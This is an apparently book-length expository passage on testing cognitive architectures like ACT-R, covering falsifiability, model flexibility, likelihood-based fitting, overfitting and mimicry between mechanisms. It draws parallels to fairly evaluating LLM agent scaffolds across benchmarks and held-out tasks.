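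Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2010) organised a challenge around Dynamic Stocks and Flows, a task that involves controlling a changing system. They found that methods for comparing models with people in tightly controlled laboratory tasks were hard to extend to more open-ended behaviour. In such tasks, one different choice near the start can put a model in a situation that no participant faced, after which there are no human responses to compare with the model's.

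### Behavioural tests and automatic tuning

When each team chooses the settings for its own model, a poor fit can be the fault of either the architecture or the settings. In *Developing and Evaluating Cognitive Architectures with Behavioural Tests*, Lane and Gobet try to solve this by writing the required behaviour as automated tests and having a program search for the best settings.

They use process tests to check that the program carries out the steps the theory describes, such as correctly updating a connection in a neural network. They use canonical results to check that the complete program behaves like people in known experiments. For a bug-fixing agent, a process test might check that the test runner starts after every edit, and a canonical result might be that the agent repairs a particular set of bugs.

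The tests also record which details of the program belong to the theory. Other researchers need to know this to rebuild an architecture and check whether its results depended on a hidden programming choice. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had reported difficulties reproducing Soar.

Lane and Gobet applied their method to theories of how people sort objects into categories. They compared CHREST, an architecture that learns by grouping information into chunks, with neural networks and two mathematical theories. The human data came from 29 experiments. Each test specified the objects to categorise, the human results and a way of measuring how far a model's results were from the human ones.

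A model may do well on one test and badly on another, so the search does not look for a single winner. It looks for the Pareto-optimal set, which contains the models that no other model beats on every test. If *E*ᵢ(*m*) is the error of model *m* on test *i*, a model *m* drops out when there is another model *m′* such that

$$E_i(m') < E_i(m) \quad \text{for every test } i$$

Suppose model A has errors of 10 and 30 on two tests, model B has errors of 20 and 20, and model C has errors of 25 and 35. C drops out because A has lower errors on both tests. A and B both remain because each has the lower error on one test.

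Lane and Gobet searched for good settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the better models and combines and alters their settings to produce new ones. They kept the same number of models for each theory. The search routinely found fits about 40% better than published ones, so earlier comparisons may have favoured the theory whose author was best at choosing settings by hand. After tuning, different theories still did better on different tasks, with no overall winner.

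Researchers can also use the thousands of models the search produces to see which settings matter. Among 10,000 neural-network models, the response-time setting had a clear best value on a test that compared response times, but not on another test. Lane and Gobet suggest that some settings, perhaps including a network's learning rate, may be necessary to run the program but do nothing to explain behaviour.

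That conclusion needs care because the analysis looked at one setting at a time. Most settings work together, including the weights in the mathematical theories, and each weight correlated only weakly with performance, at about 0.3. An evaluator who varied an agent's prompts and tools separately could likewise dismiss a prompt that helps only when the agent has a particular tool.

Automatic tuning gives each theory a fair chance to fit the data, but it also helps a very flexible theory fit data it does not explain. Critics had been making that complaint about whole cognitive architectures.

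### Whether an architecture can be wrong

A cognitive architecture predicts nothing about an experiment until someone adds task knowledge and chooses its settings. If *A* is the architecture, *K* the task knowledge and *θ* the settings, then

$$A \land K \land \theta \;\Rightarrow\; \text{predicted behaviour}$$

If people behave differently from the model, at least one of the three is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which, so the modeller can change the task knowledge and keep the architecture.

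Taatgen and Anderson give an example from the Sugar Factory task, in which participants decide each day how many workers to assign in order to reach a production target. Dieter Wallach and Lebiere built a model with only two production rules, one that made an initial guess and one that tried to retrieve what had worked before. Danilo Fum and Andrea Stocco built a model with five competing strategies and presented new data that their model fitted but the simpler one did not. A modified version of the simpler model then fitted those data too. The revision may have been correct, but if researchers can always revise a model to fit new data, they will never have to give up the architecture.

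Halbrügge (2007) concluded in *Evaluating Cognitive Models and Architectures* that architectures are too flexible to falsify and therefore too weak to count as theories. He also argued that researchers could not simply correct for this flexibility, because existing measures of a model's complexity were inadequate.

Taatgen and Anderson accept that modellers have almost unlimited freedom in choosing a model's knowledge and strategies. They reply that every scientific theory faces some version of this problem, and they recommend the usual remedies of preferring simpler models, especially those with little task-specific knowledge, and testing models on new experiments. Ideally, a model would start with only the instructions that participants receive.

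They also report a case in which experiments did change an architecture. ACT-R used to have a goal stack, a list that tracked unfinished goals without effort or error. Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton found that people's mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi depended on how long ago they had last used a goal. The goal stack could not produce that pattern, but a model that kept its goals in ordinary, fallible memory predicted the error rates accurately. Eye-movement data from another study showed that people did not remember all their goals and reconstructed some by looking at the puzzle again. ACT-R's developers then removed the goal stack.

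The episode shows that mechanisms in an architecture can fail a test, but not that ACT-R as a whole could, since the developers replaced one part and continued. Newell thought this was how architectures should develop. He relied on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists work within research programmes. A programme has a hard core of assumptions its supporters will not give up, and a protective belt of assumptions they can change when predictions fail.

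Lakatos called a research programme theoretically progressive if its changes let it account for more phenomena than before, and empirically progressive if observations confirmed its predictions. He considered a programme that only patched its failures to be pseudoscience. On this view, an architecture should be judged by whether it explains more over time, rather than by whether it has ever failed.

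*The role of falsification in the development of cognitive architectures* (Cooper, 2007) took up Newell's proposal and assessed Soar and ACT-R by Lakatos's criteria. It found that Soar, Newell's own architecture, had followed those criteria only loosely.

Schultheis continued the assessment of ACT-R in a paper for the 2009 cognitive modelling conference. ACT-R's hard core includes the separation of facts from procedures, which has been part of the theory since 1976. The formulas for choosing a rule or retrieving a fact belong to the protective belt. ACT-R had about 50 adjustable parameters, and its developers gave general advice on setting only a few of them.

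Schultheis then reviewed all 35 papers from 2007 and 2008 on the ACT-R website that presented models. Of these, 17 had made considerable changes to the protective belt, for example by adding or altering a module. Some papers still used older versions of ACT-R. Researchers rarely rebuilt old models in the current version, so nobody could be sure that the current version still explained everything earlier ones had. For instance, removing the goal stack let ACT-R account for errors it could not produce before. To show that this change was progressive, researchers would also have to check that successful models built with the stack could work without it.

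Schultheis added that an architecture should be unable to produce behaviour that people never show, a criterion that Lakatos's scheme does not emphasise. If people respond more slowly in condition A than in condition B, but modellers can just as easily use the architecture to build a model that responds more slowly in B, then the architecture does not explain the difference.

To find out what ACT-R could not do, Schultheis programmed it to imitate a universal Turing machine, a simple theoretical device that can carry out any computation. This showed that ACT-R can carry out any computation too. ACT-R's memory for facts served as the machine's tape, the goal buffer held the square the machine was reading, and production rules changed the symbol and moved to the next square. The machine had four states and six symbols, and each of the 24 combinations had its own four rules. Schultheis also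 built a different universal machine, which stores numbers in two registers and needs only three instructions.

Newell would not have minded that result by itself, because he thought any system with human-level intelligence must be able to compute anything. The Newell Test counts this ability in an architecture's favour. Schultheis objects that different universal machines take very different amounts of time over the same computation, and ACT-R can imitate many of them. A modeller therefore has considerable freedom to choose how long the model takes on a task, while people cannot choose how long their minds need.

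This is a serious criticism, but it does not prove that ACT-R can match any result. ACT-R's fixed times for perception, movement and rule firing still set a minimum time for each response. A defender might also use Young's idea of compliancy to argue that no reasonable ACT-R model of a person would contain a Turing machine. Schultheis replies that nobody has clearly defined which models are in the spirit of ACT-R, and that the architecture itself should prevent the wrong ones. Until it does, the result of a test of ACT-R will depend partly on its users' judgement.

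### Running one unchanged agent on many benchmarks

The builder of an LLM agent has much the same freedom. The scaffold corresponds to the architecture, and whatever the builder writes for one benchmark corresponds to task knowledge. If an agent meant to be general fails at bug fixing, its builder can add a bug-fixing prompt and still call it the same agent.

An evaluator can remove that freedom by fixing the model and the scaffold, then running them on benchmarks that have little in common. Each benchmark may supply its task description and the tools that are part of its environment, just as an experimenter gives participants instructions and equipment. Everything else stays the same, including the standing instructions, memory, subagents and stopping rule.

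Suppose a builder has a separate scaffold for each of three benchmarks, and an evaluator compares them with one unchanged scaffold that uses the same model:

| Benchmark | Scaffold tuned for that benchmark | One unchanged scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 70% | 60% |
| Answering airline customers | 65% | 61% |
| Researching questions on the web | 60% | 35% |
| Average | 65% | 52% |

The 65% is an average across three agents, so it doesn't describe an agent that someone could use for all three jobs. The 52% describes one agent, but the separate results for each job are more useful. They show that the unchanged scaffold is almost as good as the specialised one at handling customers but much worse at web research, so the evaluator can look for the cause. Perhaps the scaffold shortens long pages and removes the answer, which would matter less in a conversation with a customer.

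It can be hard to tell whether a scaffold is the same across benchmarks. One program could load bug-fixing instructions when it detects a code repository and different instructions when it detects an airline booking. That may be a sensible way to build a product, and the evaluator can report its results as those of a single agent, but good scores would not show that its shared parts work well on many tasks. ACT-R presents a similar difficulty when modellers turn its learning mechanisms on for one task and off for another.

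AMBR's transfer test suggests a stricter procedure, in which the builder submits a final version of the agent before the evaluator chooses a new benchmark, such as correcting spreadsheets. If the agent scored 55% and specialised agents scored 58%, this would be good evidence that the scaffold is useful beyond the tasks its builder had in mind. If it scored 20%, its earlier results probably depended on tuning, unless spreadsheets require a tool the agent lacks. The evaluator should also use tasks written after the model was trained, because even with a frozen scaffold, the model may have been trained on the answers to older tasks.

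Lakatos's criteria are useful when the builder changes the scaffold. Suppose a new rule requires the agent to check its work twice before finishing, and its bug-fixing score rises from 60% to 66%. If its customer service score falls from 61% to 52% because the agent now runs out of time, the rule has improved one skill and worsened another. If customer service stays the same and web research rises from 35% to 41%, the rule has also helped with a task it was not added to improve. The evidence is even stronger if the builder predicted that improvement before running the benchmark.

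For these comparisons, the builder has to rerun the old benchmarks after each change. ACT-R researchers seldom did the equivalent, because someone had to rebuild each old model by hand. Rerunning benchmarks on an agent mostly requires computing time and a saved copy of the earlier version.

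## What a good fit or a high score shows when settings are adjustable

A builder who reruns every benchmark after each change can still keep whichever settings happened to score best. Cognitive modellers have similar freedom because most of their models contain free parameters, settings they can adjust to match the data. For example, in the button-guessing experiment, Anderson and colleagues estimated *G/t* from the same choices that ACT-R was supposed to explain. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), argued that psychologists were wrong to treat such matches as strong support for a theory.

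One of their examples was a theory by Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe about how teenagers come to kiss or have sex for the first time. The theory treats these behaviours as contagious, so they spread when inexperienced teenagers meet experienced ones. Rodgers and Rowe adjusted the theory's twelve free parameters to match survey data, and the close match was their main evidence. But with that many parameters, the theory might have matched the surveys just as well if the teenagers had answered differently, in which case the match would be no evidence of contagion.

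### What a reader needs besides the fit

According to Roberts and Pashler, a reader needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether any of them was likely in the first place. They use a four-panel diagram to show why the theory's limits and the precision of the data both matter. Each panel plots one measure of behaviour against another, with a shaded area covering every result the theory allows and a dot with error bars marking the observed result. The dot lies inside the shaded area in all four panels, so the theory always fits. The panels show the four combinations of a narrow or wide shaded area with short or long error bars, and only the one with a narrow area and short error bars gives the theory much support.

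The same four cases can arise with an agent. Suppose separate tests of the searcher and the coder imply that the whole agent will fix 55% to 65% of bugs, while a vaguer theory implies only that it will fix more than half. The agent then fixes 60%, which fits both predictions. The table gives the Bayes factor for each prediction, which is how many times more probable this result is under that prediction than if every success rate from 0 to 100% had been equally likely.

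| Prediction | Agent fixes 60 of 100 bugs | Agent fixes 6 of 10 bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Between 55% and 65% | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| More than 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |

These figures treat all the success rates within a prediction as equally likely. The narrow prediction gains more support from ten bugs than the vague one gains from a hundred. Even with more data, the vague prediction's ratio can never rise above 2, because it excludes only half of the possible success rates.

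Rodgers and Rowe replied in 2002 that theory development should begin with a good fit, but not end with one. This is reasonable, because a theory that cannot fit the data at any setting has a serious problem, and fitting is an easy way to find that out. *Computational modeling of rhythmic expectations*, a 2025 review, takes much the same position and adds that a model should preferably generalise to new contexts without modification. Roberts and Pashler, however, could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress.

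The p-factor theory of mental disorders holds that one general tendency underlies the symptoms of many different disorders. Researchers usually test it with a bifactor model, which links every symptom to one general factor and groups of symptoms to narrower ones. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues recount in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models* that hundreds of p-factor studies appeared within a decade, and most relied on the model's good fit. But a bifactor model can fit very dissimilar data, including implausible patterns, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory. Researchers took each new fit as a successful replication, even though the estimated links between symptoms and factors differed markedly between studies.

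### Why counting parameters is not enough

The obvious way to measure flexibility is to count the free parameters, and the count does matter. In 1976 a paper under the name Sue Do Nihm proposed a law of sensation in which the perceived intensity *m* of a stimulus depends on its physical intensity *s* as follows:

$$m = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 s^2 + \dots + \beta_k s^k$$

With as many coefficients as data points, the law fits any set of results perfectly. Farrell and Lewandowsky's textbook chapter *Model Comparison* explains that the paper was a joke about curve fitting. When they fitted such a curve to simulated data, it passed through every point but swung wildly between them.

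Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in flexibility. *Model Comparison* cites two such theories of how people combine the sight of a speaker's lips with the sound of the voice. One adds the two sources together, and the other combines them by a nonlinear rule. The nonlinear theory can fit more patterns of results. Flexibility also depends on the range of values a modeller allows the parameters to take. If all the coefficients of a quadratic curve must be positive, it can be straight or U-shaped, but if negative values are allowed, it can also be an upside-down U.

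Some parameters within a model add much more flexibility than others. Ashby (2023), in *Length of the state trace*, examined a standard model of how people detect faint signals, such as a tone in noise. One parameter, sensitivity, is how well the listener can tell the tone from the noise, and another, the criterion, is how strong an impression the listener requires before answering yes. Ashby plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms, changed one parameter at a time and measured the length of the resulting curve. The criterion's curve was on average about four times as long as sensitivity's. As a result, anyone who fits the model to random data will almost always conclude that sensitivity stayed the same while the criterion changed, even though random data contain no such pattern.

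In 2022, by contrast, Bader and Moshagen fitted common statistical models to three million randomly generated data sets and concluded that the number of free parameters accounted for most of the differences in flexibility. Bonifay and colleagues object that this comparison could not isolate the effect of structure because the models had different numbers of parameters. They instead compared models with the same number of parameters.

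The number of adjustable settings is even less informative for an agent. A retry limit and a standing prompt each count as one setting, but the limit might take ten values, while the prompt can contain almost any text, including hints about particular benchmark tasks.

### Measuring what a model can predict

In 2015 Vladislav Veksler, Christopher Myers and Kevin Gluck, who had helped to run AMBR, proposed measuring flexibility directly. Their method, model flexibility analysis, starts with the measures of behaviour in an experiment and the full range of values each could take. The modeller divides this space of possible results into equal cells, runs the model with settings spread across their whole allowed range, and marks every cell that contains a prediction. The model's flexibility is then

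$$\varphi = \frac{\text{number of cells the model reaches}}{\text{total number of cells}}$$

Suppose the measures are accuracy and response time, and the modeller divides each into ten intervals, making 100 cells. A model that can reach 12 of the cells has a flexibility of 0.12, and one that can reach 70 has a flexibility of 0.70. If both fit the data, the first model's fit is more impressive. Ashby explains that Veksler and colleagues interpreted the proportion as a kind of *p*-value, the probability that the model would fit by chance. This interpretation assumes that all possible results are equally likely.

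A model's measured flexibility also depends on the size of the cells. A model with one free parameter traces a curve through the space of results. If the curve follows the diagonal, it passes through 10 cells out of 100. If the modeller makes the cells ten times narrower on both axes, the same curve passes through 100 cells out of 10,000, so the measured flexibility falls from 10% to 1% although the model is the same.

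In *Model Flexibility Analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) showed that the method can misjudge even nested models, where one model is a restricted version of the other and the right answer is clear. They recommended established techniques such as Bayes factors and cross-validation. In cross-validation, the modeller fits the model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest.

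In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) objected to using any measure of flexibility to judge how severe a test was. A good fit is persuasive only if a bad one was plausible, and flexibility shows only that a bad fit was possible. Vanpaemel proposed that the modeller instead specify a data prior, which describes how plausible each result is before anyone considers the new data. The modeller can then compare it with the prior predictive, the distribution of results that the theory predicts before fitting.

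Suppose one theory predicts that an agent will score above 50% on an easy benchmark, and another predicts a score outside 80% to 90%. The first excludes half of the possible scores and the second only a tenth, so model flexibility analysis favours the first. But similar agents have nearly always scored above 50%, and most have scored between 80% and 90%. A reasonable data prior might give the first theory a 2% chance of failing and the second a 60% chance. If the agent scores 72%, both theories fit, but the second has passed a much harder test.

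A theory's supporters and critics may supply different data priors, but they can at least publish them before the experiment. An evaluator of agents could base a data prior on the scores of similar agents.

Another approach compares the model's range of behaviour with the range that people show. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* tests a model of gambling choices across all its settings and counts the model as too flexible if it also produces patterns of choice that nobody has observed. *g-Distance* (2025) combines accommodation, which is how well a model covers the range of human behaviour, with excess flexibility, which is how far it goes beyond that range. A model that can only produce the average person's behaviour would score badly on accommodation, even if it matched the average exactly. Both methods need enough human data, because a pattern that nobody has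 observed may just be rare.

### Fitting by likelihood

The measure of fit can also mislead. A correlation shows whether predictions and results rise and fall together, so a model can have a perfect correlation even if it predicts every response time to be twice its true length. Squared error penalises that mistake, but it gives an unreliable measurement the same weight as a precise one.

Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, argued that ACT-R modellers should stop relying on these measures. Of 15 ACT-R journal papers from the previous two years, none used likelihood to evaluate a model. The likelihood of a model *m* with settings *θ* is the probability, or probability density, that it assigns to the observed data *x*₀:

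$$L(m, \theta \mid x_0) = P(x = x_0 \mid m, \theta)$$

Suppose a model predicts that a person will answer 80% of questions correctly, and the person answers 90% correctly. The squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, whether there were 10 questions or 100. Likelihood, however, depends on the number of questions. With 10 questions, the result is only 1.4 times as probable under a rival model that predicts 90% as under the first model. With 100 questions, it is 39 times as probable, so the same gap is strong evidence against the first model.

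Squared error and likelihood can also select different settings. Stocco and colleagues generated four data points from an exponential curve, with more measurement error at higher values. The last point fell out of line with the other three. Minimising squared error pulled the fitted curve towards that point, while maximising likelihood gave it less weight because the model allowed for large errors there. The two methods agree for linear models with normally distributed errors, but many of ACT-R's equations are nonlinear. Likelihood also puts accuracy and response times on one scale, so a modeller can fit both together.

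Modellers avoided likelihood partly because ACT-R is too complex for anyone to write down a formula for most of its predictions. Stocco and colleagues recommend running the model many times instead. Random noise makes the results vary from run to run, and their distribution shows how probable the human data are under the model.

Likelihood doesn't remove the problem of flexibility, because adding a free parameter can never lower the best likelihood a model can reach. Stocco and colleagues suggest comparing models with criteria such as Akaike's, which is 2*k* − 2 ln *L* for a model with *k* free parameters and a maximum likelihood of *L*. Lower is better, so an added parameter improves the score only if it raises ln *L* by more than 1. But the penalty is the same for every parameter, and Ashby's results show that their effects on flexibility can differ fourfold.

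### Choosing the best of many configurations

An agent's builder can adjust the prompt wording, number of retries, tools, budget of steps or money, and stopping rule. A configuration is one choice of all these settings. Tuning is a normal part of building an agent, and it does no harm if the builder only wants to fix a particular set of bugs. It becomes a problem when people use the score on the tuning tasks to predict performance on other tasks.

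This problem is usually called overfitting. In *Model Comparison*, Farrell and Lewandowsky demonstrate it with simulated data from a cubic curve with added noise. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to 18 of the 20 points in each data set and predicted the other two. The error on the fitted points kept falling as the curves became more complex. The error on the held-out points fell until the curves were about as complex as the true one, then rose sharply because the more complex curves were fitting the noise. In the same way, a prompt may improve a bug-fixing agent's score because it describes a quirk of the benchmark's repositories.

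A high score can come from luck alone, even if no prompt contains anything specific to the benchmark. Suppose a builder tries 20 configurations that all have a true success rate of 50%, and tests each on its own random sample of 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best configuration should score about 59%. There is a 44% chance that at least one will reach 60%. On 100 new tasks, the winner's expected score is 50% again.

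The size of the illusion depends on how many configurations the builder tries and how many tasks each one attempts:

| Configurations tried | Expected best score, 100 tasks each | Expected best score, 400 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 59% | 55% |
| 100 | 62% | 56% |

A published score of 59% is therefore hard to interpret unless readers know how many configurations were tried. The same applies to agents tuned by hand, and their builders may not have counted the versions they discarded.

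In practice, builders usually test every configuration on the same tasks, so the scores tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between the scores of any two configurations were 0.5, the expected best score among 20 configurations would be about 57% instead of 59%.

Luck also makes a real improvement harder to find. If one of the 20 configurations had a true success rate of 55%, the others had 50%, and each was tested on 100 tasks, the best one would get the highest score less than a quarter of the time. The builder would usually keep a worse one and might credit its prompt for the result.

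### How much of a tuned scaffold's gain survives

The remedy is to keep some tasks out of the tuning and use them only once, after choosing the configuration. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) did this in *GUI-HARVEST* for agents that operate a computer by viewing screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. Their system improves the scaffold automatically and leaves the model unchanged. They randomly split 361 desktop tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark into 80 for search, 80 for validation and 201 for testing.

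The system runs the agent three times on each search task and compares failed runs with successful ones. It groups failures that recur across tasks, then edits the scaffold's code to prevent them. It receives only the average scores on the validation tasks and has no access to the test tasks until tuning ends.

Yang and colleagues tuned a separate scaffold for each of six models. They published the gains on the test tasks and on all 361 tasks, and these imply the gains on the 160 tasks that the tuning had used:

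| Model | Gain on the 160 tuning tasks (points) | Gain on the 201 test tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.1 | 10.2 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 9.4 | 5.5 |

Tuning improved all six models on the test tasks, which it had not used, but every model gained less there than on the tuning tasks. The average gain was about 9 points on the tuning tasks and a little over 5 on the test tasks, so reporting only the tuning tasks would have overstated the benefit by about two-thirds. OpenCUA-32B's gain on the test tasks amounts to only about three more tasks out of 201, which is weak evidence of an improvement because many tasks succeed on one run and fail on the next. In three runs before tuning, between 12% and 20% of all the tasks, depending on the model, scored zero at least once and above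 zero at least once.

The system accepts an edit only if the average score rises on the search tasks, the validation tasks or both, and falls on neither. An edit could easily pass by chance. If it had no effect, each average would be about as likely to rise as to fall, so it would pass about a quarter of the time. If five such edits passed or failed independently, at least one would pass about 76% of the time. The true chance is somewhat lower because the system compares all five with the same earlier scores, but the system may try up to five edits in each of ten rounds, which gives useless edits more opportunities to pass.

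Yang and colleagues therefore added a check that resembles Roberts and Pashler's advice to ask what a theory rules out. Before testing an edit, the system has to record a prediction of how the agent's behaviour will change. For example, it might predict that the agent will deal with an open save dialog before declaring a task finished. A separate AI validator then compares the new runs with the prediction, and the system rejects the edit unless more of the checked tasks support the prediction than contradict it. An edit that raises the score by luck is less likely to also pass this check. But the check uses only the search tasks, so it cannot show that the change in behaviour carries over to other tasks.

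Two other tuning methods retained less of their gains on the test tasks. Starting from the same scaffold and Qwen3-VL-32B, Meta-Harness gained about 9.1 points on the 160 tasks outside the test set and 4.4 on the test tasks, while Self-Harness gained 5.3 and 2.0. Yang and colleagues gave all three methods the same model for proposing edits and the same limit of ten rounds. Without such limits, a method could win by trying more configurations. But they had to adapt the other two methods to screenshots, and those methods' developers might have done it better.

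A new benchmark is a harder test than held-out tasks from the old one, because all of a benchmark's tasks may share the same quirks. Yang and colleagues moved two of the tuned scaffolds from OSWorld to WindowsAgentArena, changing only the code that connects them to the new platform. Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 38.2% to 44.7%, and GPT-5's from 50.9% to 64.8%. These gains cannot come from overfitting to particular OSWorld tasks, but they do not show whether a scaffold tuned for one model would help another, because each model kept its own scaffold.

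The budget for each run also has to match. The system did all its tuning with a limit of 15 steps per task, and Yang and colleagues then tested the finished scaffolds with limits of 50 and 100. On the full set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.5% with its original scaffold at 15 steps, 73.4% with its tuned scaffold at 15 steps, and 79.1% with its tuned scaffold at 100 steps. Comparing 66.5% with 79.1% would credit the scaffold with almost 13 points, but nearly 6 came from allowing more steps. At all three limits, the tuned scaffolds still outscored the alternatives that Yang and colleagues compared them with.

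## When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour

A gain on held-out tasks is good evidence that a tuned scaffold works better, but it may not show why. Yang and colleagues' system might predict that an agent will deal with an open save dialog before finishing, and the new runs might confirm it. The agent may now recognise the dialog, or it may have picked up the habit of pressing Enter before it stops. Both explanations predict the same behaviour on these tasks, so rerunning the tasks will not show which is correct.

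An explanation is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind available could single it out from its rivals. Mimicry occurs when two different mechanisms predict the same observable behaviour. This problem is separate from flexibility, because two theories can make the same precise and risky prediction, and its success then supports both equally. Identifiability can also fail because a comparison is poorly designed, as when two agents differ in both model and scaffold, but mimicry can remain even in a well-designed experiment.

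### Anderson's argument about mental images

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how people store what they see and imagine. Some thought the mind uses something like pictures, while others thought it stores both visual and verbal information as propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle the matter.

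His example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares. It turns the grid by a small angle at a time until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. On the propositional theory, the mind stores a list of statements about the letter's lines, their lengths and the angles between them, and also stores the angle of the whole letter. Each step changes only the angle of the whole letter, by the same small amount as in the picture theory. If a step takes the same time in both theories, they predict the same answers and the same response times.

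Anderson then gave a general recipe for building such a mimic. His framework has three kinds of process. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. Transformation, *T*, changes one representation into another, and decoding, *D*, turns the result into a response. Suppose that *f* translates every representation in the original theory into a different one in a new format, and that the translation is reversible. The mimic then works as follows:

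1. It encodes the stimulus as the original model would, and translates the result into the new format.
2. To transform a representation, it translates it back into the old format, carries out the old transformation, and translates the result into the new format.
3. To respond, it translates the final representation back and applies the old decoding.

In symbols, the mimic's processes are

$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

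Each translation cancels the one before it, so the response is the same for every stimulus:

$$D^*(T^*(E^*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))$$

The recipe works only if the translation preserves every distinction in the original theory, because otherwise nobody could reverse it. To match response times, each step of the mimic must also take as long as the original step, although it seems to involve more work. Anderson assumed that the mimic could make up for this by running its operations faster, and pointed out that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. He added that a mimic can usually use a more direct method. For example, the propositional model of letter rotation changes an angle directly, without building a grid.

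Evidence can support or refute a representation together with the processes that use it, so Anderson did not conclude that theories of the mind are untestable. If a prediction fails, every equivalent model fails too. No model based on pictures or propositions could yet explain all the findings on imagery, and he thought that building one that could would be more worthwhile than trying to decide between the two.

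### Objections to the argument

Zenon Pylyshyn, a critic of the picture theory, had already written that researchers should analyse a representation and its processes as a pair, and Anderson quoted him on this. But Pylyshyn did not accept Anderson's conclusion. In a 1979 reply, he argued that producing the right responses is too weak a standard for a theory of the mind. He thought a theory should also use a fixed set of basic operations to explain why some problems take more work than others.

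*The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture* (Varma, 2014) recounts an example from the vision scientist David Marr. In decimal notation, it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten. In binary, the same number is 1111101000, which makes this much harder to see, but powers of two become obvious. A machine that stores numbers in binary can answer every question that a decimal machine can, but if it must also be quick with powers of ten and slow with powers of two, as a decimal machine would be, its designer has to adjust its speed for each kind of question.

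Another critic, Hayes-Roth (1978), argued in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem did not support his conclusions. Hayes-Roth listed five fallacies in Anderson's argument, including the belief that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories. For example, a theory might hold that people remember a face only as having a large nose and thin lips. Many faces fit that description, so nobody could recover the original picture from it. The theory would predict that people confuse those faces, while a theory of detailed mental pictures would not.

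These objections limit what the proof shows, but they don't refute it. Anderson had excluded translations that lose distinctions, and had acknowledged the assumption about speed. The proof shows that a mimic exists, but the mimic may not be a plausible theory or one that anyone had proposed. Experiments may therefore distinguish between the theories that psychologists hold. If the results favour one theory, supporters of the other can still revise theirs to mimic it, and psychologists must then judge whether the revision is reasonable.

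Anderson remained pessimistic about inferring mechanisms from behaviour. In his 1990 book *The Adaptive Character of Thought*, he wrote that infinitely many mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and that "it is time we stopped fooling ourselves". He turned to rational analysis, which predicts behaviour by working out what would best serve a person's goals, given their environment and a few limits on what they can compute.

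His analysis of memory treats remembering as a search with costs. If *P* is the probability that the person needs a particular memory, *G* is the gain from retrieving it and *C* is the cost of trying, a rational system tries the most useful memories first and stops when

$$P < \frac{C}{G}$$

If a successful retrieval is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, the search should stop once the chance of needing the next memory falls below 10%. This rule predicts which memories people will fail to retrieve, but it doesn't specify how the brain stores them.

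An economist and a cognitive psychologist who reviewed *The Adaptive Character of Thought* doubted that rational analysis avoided the problem. Anderson's predictions depended on claims about mechanisms, such as a small short-term memory or a search that takes one memory at a time. His model also reproduced the observed pattern of forgetting only after careful tuning of its extra assumptions. Varma is more favourable to rational analysis and treats it as a separate level of explanation. For example, Soar and ACT-R are both meant to behave rationally but use different mechanisms. On either view, rational analysis can predict behaviour correctly without identifying the mechanism.

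### Serial and parallel search

The best-studied case of mimicry concerns whether the mind handles items one at a time or all at once, one of the oppositions on Newell's list. In 1966 Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits, then showed them a single digit and asked whether it was in the set. Each additional digit in memory added about 40 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the digit they are shown with the remembered ones in turn.

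*Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (Townsend, 1990) reviews two decades of work showing that a parallel search can produce the same line. The simplest version assumes that comparison times follow an exponential distribution, so an unfinished comparison is equally likely to finish in the next moment however long it has been running. If comparisons finish at rate *V*, a serial search of two items spends an average of 1/*V* on each.

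Now suppose that a parallel search starts both items together and divides the same total rate between them, so each runs at *V*/2. The probability that neither has finished by time *t* is

$$e^{-Vt/2} \times e^{-Vt/2} = e^{-Vt}$$

This is also the probability that the serial search has not finished its first item. When one item in the parallel search finishes, the other receives the whole rate *V*. Its earlier progress makes no difference, because exponential times have no memory, so its remaining time has the same distribution as the serial search's second item. In both searches, the time to finish both items has the probability density

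$$g(t) = V^2 t e^{-Vt}$$

and a mean of 2/*V*. Even the order in which the items finish gives nothing away if the serial search is equally likely to start with either one.

The same argument applies to longer lists. The table sets 1/*V* at 40 milliseconds and adds a parallel search with unlimited capacity, which processes every item at the full rate *V* however many items there are.

| Items in memory | Serial search | Parallel search sharing a total rate *V* | Parallel search with each item at rate *V* |
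|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 3 | 120 ms | 120 ms | 73 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |

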